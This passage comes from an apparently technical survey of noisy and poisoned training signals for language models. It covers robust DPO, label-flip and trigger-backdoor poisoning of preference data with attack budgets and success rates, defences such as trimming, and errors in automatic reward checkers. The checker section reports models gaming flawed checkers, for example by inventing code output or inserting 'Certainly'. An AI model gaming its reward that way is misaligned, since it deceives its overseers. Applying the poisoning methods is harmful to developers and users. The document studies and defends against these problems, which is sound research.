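Robust DPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO at a flip rate of 10%, but its lead shrank as the rate rose, and at 40% it was 4.2 points behind. On HH_Golden, it led by 3.2 points at 10% and trailed by 1.8 at 40%. Label smoothing made little difference at any flip rate. The theorems do not cover pairs whose labels are certain to be wrong, so these failures do not contradict them.

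FA-DPO stayed close to its clean accuracy at the higher flip rates because it can reverse all the labels in a region once it has identified that region. It did better at 40% than at 10%, perhaps because more flipped pairs make the region easier to find. However, the test favours FA-DPO because the method and the simulation both use a logistic model of the same kind of features. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by letting FA-DPO use only length, but length was also one of the features that determined the flips. FA-DPO could not detect the errors of annotators who misjudge answers for reasons unrelated to these features.

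The method also needs a good starting point, which its theorems assume. To get one, Xu and colleagues first train the flip model alone. On HH_Golden with 20% flips, accuracy was 97% to 99% with this step and 77% to 85% without it.

Accuracy and output quality did not always change together. With 40% of the labels flipped, DPO's accuracy on UltraFeedback was close to chance, but its win rate was 64%, compared with 67% without flips. FA-DPO's win rate was 70%. Its advantage over DPO on this dataset was about 5 points in win rate and 19 points in accuracy. On HH_Golden, FA-DPO had a large advantage on both measures.

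Pan and colleagues also tested milder errors. They used a model trained on the original labels to set each answer's flip probability, so the rates varied gradually rather than being only zero or one. They then replaced CleanRM's individual rates with a single rate for all answers but kept the unbiased loss.

| Training method | HelpSteer (R²) | UltraFeedback (R²) | PKU-SafeRLHF (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
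| Plain training | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Unbiased loss, one flip rate | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Forward correction, individual rates | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Unbiased loss, individual rates (CleanRM) | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The single rate achieved about half of CleanRM's gain on HelpSteer and a quarter on PKU-SafeRLHF. So a correction designed for uniform flips can still help when the rates vary moderately, but it leaves much of the damage. The unbiased loss beat forward correction here, but Patrini and colleagues found the reverse for images of digits, so neither is better in general.

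CleanRM has an advantage over most of its competitors because it sees correct labels for 5% of the training data. Eight of the competing methods also used these labels, and the best of those eight reached 0.29 on HelpSteer. The main comparison includes no model trained on the clean 5% alone. This simple approach might have done well, since it would have had well over a thousand ratings on HelpSteer and every method started from an existing reward model.

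The SelectiveRM experiments set a flip rate for each class of label, regardless of the answer, so they do not settle how well the method handles example-dependent errors, the kind that motivated it. Forward correction was designed for these conditions, yet with 20% flips it raised R² on HelpSteer only from 0.09 to 0.12, while SelectiveRM reached 0.31. The theorem behind forward correction can be valid without guaranteeing a large gain on a finite dataset. In Pan and colleagues' test with varying flip rates, SelectiveRM still scored 0.29 on HelpSteer, more than any other method without access to clean labels.

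### Errors that nobody added

Among these experiments, Xu and colleagues came closest to testing natural errors when they trained on the original UltraFeedback labels (the first column of their table). FA-DPO was 4.9 points more accurate than DPO, but both had a win rate of 67%. Robust DPO was 1.9 points more accurate than DPO, although the two losses are identical when the assumed flip rate is zero. Either Xu and colleagues assumed a rate above zero, or differences of about two points can arise by chance.

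The other experiments avoid natural errors or leave them uncorrected. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* uses three datasets chosen because few of their labels looked wrong, so they suit controlled flips but not the study of natural errors. Wu used HH-RLHF, which probably contains many errors, but treated its original labels as the clean baseline. Song and colleagues did correct some natural errors in HH-RLHF as part of their audit, with little effect on test accuracy.

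A direct test would be to train on ordinary labels and evaluate the result against careful expert labels for separate pairs. Xu and colleagues removed pairs with nearly equal ratings from their test set, but the remaining labels come from the same AI judge as the training labels, so a method that removes that judge's biases scores lower on the test.

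## Experiments: deliberate poisoning of preference data

Other experiments simulate poisoning, in which an attacker deliberately alters training data. Researchers usually report what share of the dataset the attacker may alter and how far the trained model moved in the direction the attacker wanted.

### What attackers control, know and want

The weakest attacker in these studies controls only labels. This could be a dishonest annotator, or someone with many fake accounts on a crowdsourcing site. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, consider label-only attacks the most realistic threat. A stronger attacker also writes some of the texts that annotators compare, for example by contributing pairs to a public dataset.

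An attacker who controls the texts can plant a trigger, a rare phrase that sets off unwanted behaviour when it appears in a prompt. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on reward models, cites an attack by Pathmanathan and colleagues that poisoned 0.5% of the preference data and implanted harmful triggered behaviour through DPO. Triggers probably need little poisoned data because hardly any clean pairs contain them, so few clean labels contradict the poisoned ones.

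Attackers may also want to cause a specific behavior without a trigger, or to make a model worse in general. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark for language models, tested content injection, which makes a model mention a chosen name or product, and alignment deterioration, which makes its answers worse on a measure such as helpfulness. Larger models were not inherently more resistant to these attacks.

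In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that attacks on simulated robots worked almost as well when the attacker did not know the reward model's design. Success also fell only slowly as the attacker saw less of the dataset.

### Promoting or demoting one outcome

Wu and colleagues studied an attacker who flips labels to raise or lower the score of a single outcome, such as one answer or one stretch of robot behaviour. To make the task hard, they promoted the outcome that a clean reward model scored lowest and demoted the one it scored highest. In a promotion attack, the attacker tries to make the chosen outcome outscore as many others as possible. The table gives the success rate of their best promotion attacks.

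| Task | Labels flipped | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness of chatbot answers | 0.3% | 100% |
| Product reviews | 1% | 60% to 70% |
| Product reviews | 5% | 100% |
| Hopper, a simulated robot | 5% | Over 60% |
| Hopper | 10% | About 90% |
| Reacher and Walker, two other robots | 10% | Just over 50% |
| Atari video games | 5% | Up to nearly 50% |

The chatbot dataset has about 30,000 pairs, so 0.3% is about 90 labels. Wu and colleagues say so few are enough because the dataset draws on a limited set of prompts and answers, and many pairs contain an answer identical or similar to the target. They ran this experiment only once because of its cost. The result still fits the lower bound of Zhang and colleagues for numeric rewards, in which an adversary uses its whole budget on the option with the fewest records.

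The effect persisted after reinforcement learning. For a randomly chosen target answer, the trained policy gave that answer 93% of the time when 1% of labels were flipped and 99% when 5% were, compared with less than 1% without an attack. The reward model's accuracy on test pairs hardly changed in any task, since few test pairs involve the target. A developer who checks only average accuracy would miss the attack.

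Attacks on a linear reward model for the product reviews reached 100% success at a budget of 10%, twice that needed for the neural network. The linear model was almost as accurate on test pairs (91.5% against 92.3%), but the neural network had fitted all its training labels. This may be why false labels influenced the network more easily. If so, theorems about linear models could understate the risk for neural networks.

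### The same attack with fewer flips

Kusaka and colleagues asked how few flips an attacker needs to produce a given reward model. They start with a model whose features are fixed, so that training adjusts only the final layer. Let v_i be the feature difference between the two outputs in pair i, and let η_i be the share of labels that favour the first. Training stops when

Σ η_i v_i = Σ σ(r·v_i) v_i,

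where r holds the parameters of the final layer. The labels appear only on the left, in a sum with one entry per feature. Any two sets of labels with the same sum therefore produce the same reward model. A dataset with far more pairs than features offers many such sets, and one of them may differ from the honest labels in fewer places than the original attack does.

To test this on language models, Kusaka and colleagues took an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make a model's answers longer. They computed a version that flips fewer labels, then trained models with DPO on the data poisoned by each attack.

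| Dataset and model | Pairs per feature | Flips saved | Longer answers, original attack | Longer answers, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 18 | 11% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 39 | 30% | 108% | 87% |
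| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30% | 55% | 27% |

The reduction in flips grows with the number of pairs per feature, as the theory predicts. On a third dataset, which had fewer training pairs than features, the method did not reduce the number of flips. On HH-RLHF, the attacks with fewer flips were also weaker. For Phi-3.5-mini, 30% fewer flips halved the effect, so each remaining flip achieved less. The theory guarantees an identical reward model only if the features stay fixed and the attacker can change the share of labels for a pair by any amount. In these experiments, DPO retrained the whole network, and the attacker had to flip whole labels.

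Kusaka and colleagues prove that, with fixed features, adding features never makes a given target easier for an attacker to reach, because extra features add conditions that the attacker must meet. This is consistent with the bounds of Zhou and colleagues, which get worse as the number of features grows. In those worst-case bounds the attacker also chooses the target, and extra features offer more directions that the data cover poorly.

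### When an attack must fail

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, derive conditions under which no attacker with a limited number of label flips can reach a given target policy. They study DPO for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in the features, up to normalisation. Training settles where the gradient of the loss is zero, and flipping the label of pair i changes that gradient by the vector βv_i, whatever the current policy is. To make training settle on the target, the attacker needs flips whose changes add up to −g, where g is the gradient of the clean loss at the target.

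If no feature vector is longer than 1, no single change is longer than 2β. The attacker therefore needs at least

|g| / (2β)

flips. Since g is a sum over all pairs, it grows in proportion to the dataset, and so does this minimum. Making a dataset ten times larger does not reduce the share of labels that the attacker must control. The bounds of Zhou and colleagues contain the same trade-off, but they start from the budget and ask how far an adversary can move the parameters.

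A sharper condition takes account of directions. Suppose no change is longer than B, and no two changes have a cosine similarity above μ in absolute value. The squared length of a sum of K changes contains K squared lengths and K(K − 1) products of different changes, so it is at most

B² · (K + μK(K − 1)).

If |g|² exceeds this value, no attack with K flips can reach the target. Diverse pairs make a dataset harder to poison because their changes add up to less. With B = 1, μ = 0.1 and K = 1,000, the sum has a length of at most 318, whereas 1,000 changes in the same direction would add up to 1,000.

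In practice the condition is fragile because μ is the largest similarity between any two pairs in the dataset, so two nearly identical pairs are enough to bring it close to 1 and remove the benefit. Yang and colleagues also allow for an attacker who only needs to get close to the target, which makes the condition harder to satisfy. A dataset that satisfies the condition for one target policy may still be vulnerable to others.

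Failing the test does not mean that an attack exists. Deciding whether some set of flips reaches a target is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every dataset. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by choosing the flips first and defining the target as the result of those flips. Their search methods recovered all 7 flips among 50 pairs of Reddit answers, and the resulting policy was about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the target. These experiments show that an attacker can find a small set of flips if one exists, but not how often one exists for a target that an attacker would want.

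### Added pairs, and whether DPO is safer

An attacker who can add new pairs has more freedom. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculate how many added pairs would make the learner adopt a target policy, assuming the attacker knows everything about the learner and can create a pair with any feature difference. Their comparison of RLHF and DPO covers one-step problems.

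With no honest data, only the regularisation term resists the attacker. This term, with weight λ, penalises large reward parameters in RLHF and large departures from the reference policy's parameters in DPO. The attacker's most efficient pairs oppose it with a strength of

z / (1 + e^z),

where z is the pair's reward gap under the target. The value is low for small gaps, and for large gaps the learner already agrees with the label and hardly responds. It peaks at 0.278, near z = 1.28. If the attacker accepts only a negligible error, the number of pairs needed is therefore about

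- 3.6 · λ · |ω|² for RLHF, where ω holds the target's reward parameters, and
- 3.6 · λ · |θ† − θ_ref|² for DPO, where θ† and θ_ref hold the parameters of the target and the reference policy.

Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible to poisoning, relative to RLHF, as the target policy moves further from the reference policy, but this depends on how developers set the regularization strength λ. If both methods use the same features, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives reward model parameters ω = β(θ† − θ_ref). With the same λ, an attacker then needs 1/β² times as many poisoned pairs for DPO as for RLHF, or 100 times as many at β = 0.1. But at that β, ω is a tenth the size of θ† − θ_ref, so the same λ restrains the reward model much less. Multiplying λ by 100 for the reward model would remove DPO's advantage.

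The comparison is less informative when the dataset also contains honest pairs. For RLHF with 10,000 honest pairs and an ω of length 1, the theorem shows that about 72,000 added pairs are enough if λ is small. That is about seven times the original dataset, though far fewer might be enough. For DPO, the theorem gives a minimum number of added pairs, which falls by one for each honest pair. With λ = 1 and a distance of 10 between target and reference, the minimum is at most 359 minus the size of the dataset, so it is negative for any dataset of practical size. Nika and colleagues point out that the DPO bound is only meaningful for distant targets or small datasets.

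The attacks on real models do not settle the question either, because the attackers had different powers and goals. Wu and colleagues needed to corrupt 1% of labels to make an RLHF policy repeat a chosen answer, while Pathmanathan and colleagues needed to poison 0.5% of the data to implant a trigger through DPO.

### Random-noise remedies against chosen flips

Wu and colleagues tried several existing defences, most of them designed for classification. One discards statistical outliers, another discards labels with a high loss, and a third, called ALIBI, adds noise during training to limit the influence of each label. None of the three noticeably weakened the attack on chatbot answers, even though only 0.3% of labels were false. ALIBI helped for two of the three robots, but attacks that falsified 10% of labels remained fairly successful against every defence.

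Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, directly tested remedies for random noise. They used 160,000 pairs of Reddit answers from the SHP dataset, represented by 384 fixed features, and flipped 30% of the labels in three ways: at random, on the pairs with the largest feature differences, and to push the policy towards a chosen target. The table shows the KL divergence from the policy that ordinary DPO learns from the unflipped labels. Lower values mean the flips did less damage, but they do not measure answer quality.

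| Training method | Random flips | Flips on pairs with the largest differences | Flips chosen for a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Unbiased loss (robust DPO) | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Less weight for high-loss labels | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| DPO with a penalty on distance from the reference policy | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
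| Trimming with the same penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

When given the correct flip rate of 30%, the unbiased loss of Chowdhury and colleagues removed about three quarters of the damage from random flips. When an attacker chose the flips to move the policy towards a target, the same loss made the damage almost four times as large. Random flips shrink the gaps, and the loss corrects for this by pushing every gap further in the direction of its label. But a targeted attack changes the average direction of the labels, so the correction moves the policy further towards the target.

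Giving less weight to high-loss labels fails for a related reason. Once the model begins to fit the false labels, the honest labels that contradict them have a high loss, so the method gives less weight to the honest labels instead.

### Trimming and its cost

Yang and colleagues designed trimming for an attacker who can flip at most K labels. Flipping the label of pair i changes the gradient of the loss by βv_i, so the length of this vector measures how much damage the flip could do. Trimming removes the K pairs with the longest vectors, whether or not their labels are false, and trains on the rest. An attacker who controls only labels cannot influence which pairs trimming removes, because flipping a label doesn't change the length.

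Trimming worked very well when the flips were on exactly those pairs, but only 42% of the targeted attack's flips were among the pairs removed. Trimming also discarded many honest pairs, and the result was slightly worse than with no defence. The penalty alone reduced the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and combining it with trimming reduced it to 0.118, so most of the protection came from keeping the policy close to its starting point.

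That protection does some harm when the data is clean. The penalty alone produced a divergence of 0.069 on clean data, more than ordinary DPO showed when 30% of the labels were flipped at random. Trimming clean data on the false assumption that 30% of labels were wrong produced a divergence of 0.018. A softer version, which reduces the weight of high-impact pairs without removing them, produced a divergence of 0.007 but protected less well against flips on those pairs.

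Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the attacker's budget. Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets. They measured the divergence over the two answers in each test pair, so their divergence values are not comparable with those above.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Trimming with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 |
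| SHP | 10% | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| SHP | 20% | 0.076 | 0.038 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 10% | 0.034 | 0.048 |
| HH-RLHF | 20% | 0.083 | 0.066 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 10% | 0.024 | 0.027 |
| UltraFeedback | 20% | 0.049 | 0.029 |

With 5% of labels flipped, the defence did more harm than the attack on all three datasets. It was clearly worthwhile only at 20% and above, where an attacker would have to control at least one label in five. In a further test with 20% of labels flipped, the defence beat ordinary DPO for every assumed budget K from 0% to 32%, mainly because the penalty does not depend on K. Yang and colleagues could also choose a good K by comparing policies with the clean policy, which a developer under attack does not have.

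The theorem behind trimming is weaker than the experiments suggest. Let S be the total length of the K largest vectors and δ the length of the next one. In a dataset of N pairs, K flips can change the average slope by at most S/N without any defence. The simplest bound for trimming, which also counts the loss of honest pairs as an error, is

(S + Kδ)/N + Kδ/(N − K),

and this is never smaller than S/N. If all vectors have length 1 and K is 30% of N, the two values are 1.03 and 0.30. A tighter version of the bound uses the actual error from removing honest pairs, which can be small if those pairs resemble the rest. Yang and colleagues accordingly do not claim that trimming beats ordinary DPO for every attack. Their guarantee also requires linear log-probabilities, and they have tested the method beyond that setting only on a network with eight hidden units.

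### Are the bounds loose or the attacks weak?

For average performance, the worst-case bounds far exceed the observed damage. Zhou and colleagues' bound for full coverage is at least about 98, ignoring constants, with 384 features, 5% of labels altered and reward gaps of up to 1, although no policy can lose more than 1 in that setting. The targeted attack with the same budget and number of features caused a divergence of 0.015 on SHP. A standard inequality limits the average change in the probability of choosing either answer to the square root of half the divergence, or 9 percentage points. The policy therefore loses at most 0.09 of reward compared with clean training if no reward gap exceeds 1.

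Part of the difference comes from the attack. At a budget of 5%, it cancelled only about a third of the slope between the clean data and the attack's target, compared with roughly 90% at a budget of 30% on SHP. The search picks flips one at a time, so a better search might achieve more with the same number of flips. The attack also targeted a particular policy, whereas the worst-case adversary aims for the largest possible loss of reward.

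The pessimism of the bounds looks justified for attacks on a single answer. Wu and colleagues gained full control of an answer's score by corrupting 0.3% of labels, while average accuracy barely changed. The bounds have to cover the loss on any output, including one that appears in very few pairs, so they give only weak guarantees even when so few labels are corrupted. An average over test prompts mostly reflects outputs with many honest labels. When an attack targets one answer, the number of honest labels relevant to that answer matters more than the size of the dataset.

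## Experiments: reinforcement learning with noisy numeric rewards

Random errors in numeric rewards often do little harm, because they can leave the ranking of policies unchanged. Suppose the true reward r is 0 or 1, and the observed reward is wrong with probability ρ whatever the learner does. The average observed reward is then

(1 − 2ρ)r + ρ.

At ρ = 0.2, a policy that succeeds 70% of the time has an average observed reward of 0.62, and a policy that succeeds 50% of the time has 0.50. The better policy still has the higher average, but the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.12, so the learner needs roughly 2.8 times as much data to detect it.

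With numeric rewards, random flips shrink all reward gaps by the same factor, so the order of any two policies stays the same as long as ρ is below one half. But random flips in preference labels shrink large reward gaps more than small ones, which can reverse the order of outputs that nobody compared directly.

With a KL penalty, even this otherwise harmless noise has a small effect, because it shrinks the reward but not the penalty. Maximising (1 − 2ρ)r − β · KL gives the same policy as maximising the clean reward with a KL coefficient of β/(1 − 2ρ). If β is 0.1 and ρ is 0.2, the effective coefficient is about 0.17, so the policy stays closer to the reference policy than the developers intended. Longer training does not correct this.

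### When random flips change the best policy

The rescaling argument fails if episodes vary in length. Over an episode of n steps, the flips add about ρn to the observed total, so the learner can collect more reward by prolonging the episode. Suppose a robot earns 1 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode, and 0 on every other step. At ρ = 0.1, reaching the goal in ten steps earns an observed total of 1.8 on average, while wandering for 100 steps without reaching it earns 10, so the robot learns to avoid the goal.

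It also fails if flip rates differ between states. Suppose one action succeeds 80% of the time but leads to a state where 30% of rewards flip, and another succeeds 70% of the time and leads to a state where 5% flip. Their average observed rewards are 0.62 and 0.68, so the worse action looks better even though both flip rates are well below one half.

*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) points out that with more than two reward levels, noise can change the best policy even if it follows the same rule in every state. For example, a sensor might record the top reward of 2 as 0 in 60% of cases and make no other errors. The top reward then averages 0.8, so an action worth 1 looks better.

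### Surrogate rewards

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, adapted the unbiased loss for noisy labels to this problem. Their learner replaces each observed reward with a surrogate whose average equals the true reward. For rewards of 0 and 1 with flip rate ρ, an observed 1 becomes (1 − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ) and an observed 0 becomes −ρ/(1 − 2ρ). At ρ = 0.2 these are 1.33 and −0.33. The surrogate then averages 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1 when the true reward is 1, and 0 when the true reward is 0. This removes the constant ρ that the noise added at each step, so the learner no longer has that incentive to prolong episodes.

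With more than two reward levels, the learner multiplies the list of levels by the inverse of a confusion matrix C, which is equivalent to the transition matrix for labels. The learner must first divide continuous rewards into intervals. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with surrogate rewards still converges to the best policy. The bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of 1/det(C)², which for two levels is the same 1/(1 − 2ρ)² as for preference labels.

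A learner that does not know C estimates it by majority vote. For each state and action, it takes the most frequent observed reward as the true one and counts how often the other observations differ. This works only if the true reward is fixed and the learner can observe it repeatedly, with errors drawn anew each time. A reward model returns the same score every time for the same input, so this method would estimate the noise as zero.

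The table gives average scores in CartPole, where a cart balances a pole for up to 200 steps, and in two Atari games.

| Task and algorithm | Noise level | Uncorrected rewards | Surrogate, C known | Surrogate, C estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, Q-learning | 10% | 170 | 166 | 182 |
| CartPole, Q-learning | 30% | 135 | 149 | 161 |
| CartPole, Q-learning | 70% | 57 | 178 | 172 |
| Phoenix, PPO | 10% | 4,609 | 7,586 | 5,669 |
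| Phoenix, PPO | 30% | 2,600 | 4,172 | 2,589 |
| Seaquest, PPO | 10% | 849 | 1,611 | 2,334 |
| Seaquest, PPO | 30% | 409 | 728 | 262 |

CartPole gives a reward of +1 for every step, and the noise turns some of these rewards into −1. At noise levels of 10% and 30%, the average reward stays positive, so balancing the pole is still the best policy and the correction changes little. At 70%, the average reward is −0.4 per step, so a learner that maximizes the noisy rewards should drop the pole at once. Without the correction, the five algorithms tested scored between 12 and 57. It is puzzling that the estimated matrix works at this level, since a majority vote should pick the wrong reward when most observations are wrong.

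In the Atari games, even 10% noise greatly lowered scores, probably partly because points are rare. If the player scores on 1% of frames and 10% of rewards flip, false points outnumber real ones by eleven to one, and any policy that keeps the player alive collects them. Averaged over five games, the surrogate raised scores by 70% with the true matrix and by 85% with the estimated one. The estimated matrix did not help reliably, though. In Seaquest at 30% noise, using it gave a lower score than no correction. Each result averages only three training runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

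### Automatic checkers for language models

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a checker compares a mathematical result with an answer key or runs generated code against tests. It can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). With rates FP and FN, the average observed reward is

FP + J · r, where J = 1 − FP − FN.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J was 0.50. Code tests more often err by accepting wrong programs, because they cover too few cases.

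Most of these studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces the answer. Subtracting the average removes the constant FP. There is also no bonus per step, because the whole answer receives one reward.

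Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to this procedure. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, it changes at the rate

−η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. If J is positive, p falls towards zero. If J is zero, training drifts, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. Noise therefore affects the speed of learning but not its endpoint, as long as the checker is better than chance.

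Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training time, but their formulas for late training imply a longer delay if there are false negatives. With FP and FN both at 25%, reducing the model's error rate to 1% takes about four times as many steps as with a perfect checker, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about fourteen times as many. With a perfect checker, the rewards hardly vary once most answers are right, so σ is small and the few remaining mistakes get a strong correction. False negatives keep σ large, which weakens that correction.

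Early in training, false positives are worse than false negatives, because most answers are wrong and randomly accepting some of them makes the rewards vary more. The paper's experiments with a small Qwen model on Python tasks fit this. Gupta and Joshi report that, at a J of 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

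### How much random error training tolerates

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems and flipped test results at random. When they flipped the results of all answers in a group together, the average test score stayed within 1 point of the 89.0% reached without flips at flip rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. The evaluation used only 90 problems, and a loss of nearly 3 points at a 20% flip rate is within the uncertainty.

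Flipping the results of single answers lowered the final score more than flipping whole groups at the same rate. At 10%, the final score was 86.3% with single-answer flips, 88.3% with whole-group flips and 88.4% with clean rewards. A whole-group flip reverses every advantage in the group, so on average this noise multiplies every advantage by 1 − 2ρ. A single flip changes which answers in the group look better than others. Both kinds of flip give the same average reward but different final scores, so the error rate alone does not determine the outcome.

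Other models tolerate less noise. In experiments by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi summarise, Qwen2.5-7B reached 76% on MATH-500 without flipped rewards and 72% with 40% flipped, but learned nothing at 50%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reports a theorem in which noise leads to a worse final policy, and experiments that show the same, with losses from 0.2 to 30.7 points. These runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty, which Rad and colleagues' result about endpoints leaves out.

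The surrogate reward of Wang and colleagues has no effect in GRPO if the learner applies it before normalising rewards within each group. For a 0/1 reward, the surrogate is (observed reward − FP)/J. Subtracting the group's average removes the FP, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the J, so the advantages are unchanged. Current methods therefore correct the advantages after this normalisation. *Noise-corrected GRPO* does so with estimated flip rates, and its tests included learned reward models whose scores had been converted to "right" or "wrong". Gupta and Joshi report a largest gain of 6.7 points in those tests. In a calibration test, one of these reward models, AceMath-7B-RM, rejected 39% of correct answers but accepted only 2% of wrong ones.

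### Random rewards that improved a model

Random rewards have a J of zero, so training on them should not improve a model. In *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Shao and colleagues, they nevertheless raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Gupta and Joshi add that most of Qwen's gain also disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

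Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change the probability of an output. They argue that clipping strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, and that this model tends to reason in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, it argues that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that strong models outside the Qwen family can also benefit from random rewards.

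Memorisation is another explanation for the gain. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text in 55% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 4%, which suggests that the Qwen model had seen the problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also traces much of the gain to the chat template, the standard formatting around a prompt. The template lowered the untrained model's accuracy, and training mostly restored it to the level reached without a template. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs in the model's internal activity that training had activated memorised answers. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, but Llama and OLMo models did not.

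Memorised problems cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on "questions" made of random tokens. When an instruction to solve a maths problem preceded the tokens, accuracy on real held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The same training without the instruction gave a sharply different result. The paper's explanation is that the model could already do the task, and that some random updates made this ability easier to use.

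If a model also improves when the reward carries no information, its improvement under 30% noise does not show that it learned from the noisy reward. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. A fair test compares the result with a run on random rewards and uses problems published after the model's release.

### Errors that repeat

These experiments draw new random flips each time, but many real errors repeat. A wrong answer key marks the correct answer wrong on every attempt at the question. A reward model also repeats its errors, even if they came from random label flips. Training that works with 30% random flips in the rewards may therefore fail with a reward model trained on labels with 30% flips.

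Shao and colleagues had also trained on wrong answer keys, again with surprisingly good results. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked these keys and found that at least 16% were actually correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had not recognised the right answer in a different notation. After removing the correct keys, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. The model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on clean data, about the same as when rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. When trained on answer keys drawn at random, the model did worse than before training.

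Zhu and Kang then tried five improved versions of GRPO with half the answer keys wrong. None did clearly better than the ordinary version, and all stayed more than 3 points below training on clean data. One of the five corrects for random noise, but it assumes that errors are unrelated to the question, whereas the wrong keys here came from a model's typical mistakes.

They also studied natural errors, which are mostly absent from the experiments on preference labels. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and had to correct 62% of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

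Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) separated random from repeatable errors most directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models on sums of decimal numbers, where the true reward is easy to compute, and added one kind of error at a time to the checker. The table gives the share of new problems each model solved in a single attempt after 500 training steps.

| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
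|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
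| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mainly slowed learning, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps when the checker rejected half of OLMo's correct answers. Repeatable false negatives did little harm because the models learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo produced repetitive English words that the language detector misclassified.

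Repeatable false positives did lasting damage because the models learned to produce them. Under the "Certainly" rule, most answers opened with the word and then solved the problem, but once nearly every answer earned the full reward, the reward no longer guided the model to improve. The "python" rule led the models to write code and make up its output, so training reinforced behavior that produced wrong answers.

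To predict which errors are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues average the true advantage of all answers that contain a given phrase. A positive value means answers with the phrase are better than average. They ran 51 further experiments with OLMo in which the checker accepted any answer containing a certain three-word phrase. Four of these experiments illustrate the pattern.

| Phrase | Share of answers at the start | Average true advantage | Final true reward |
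|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

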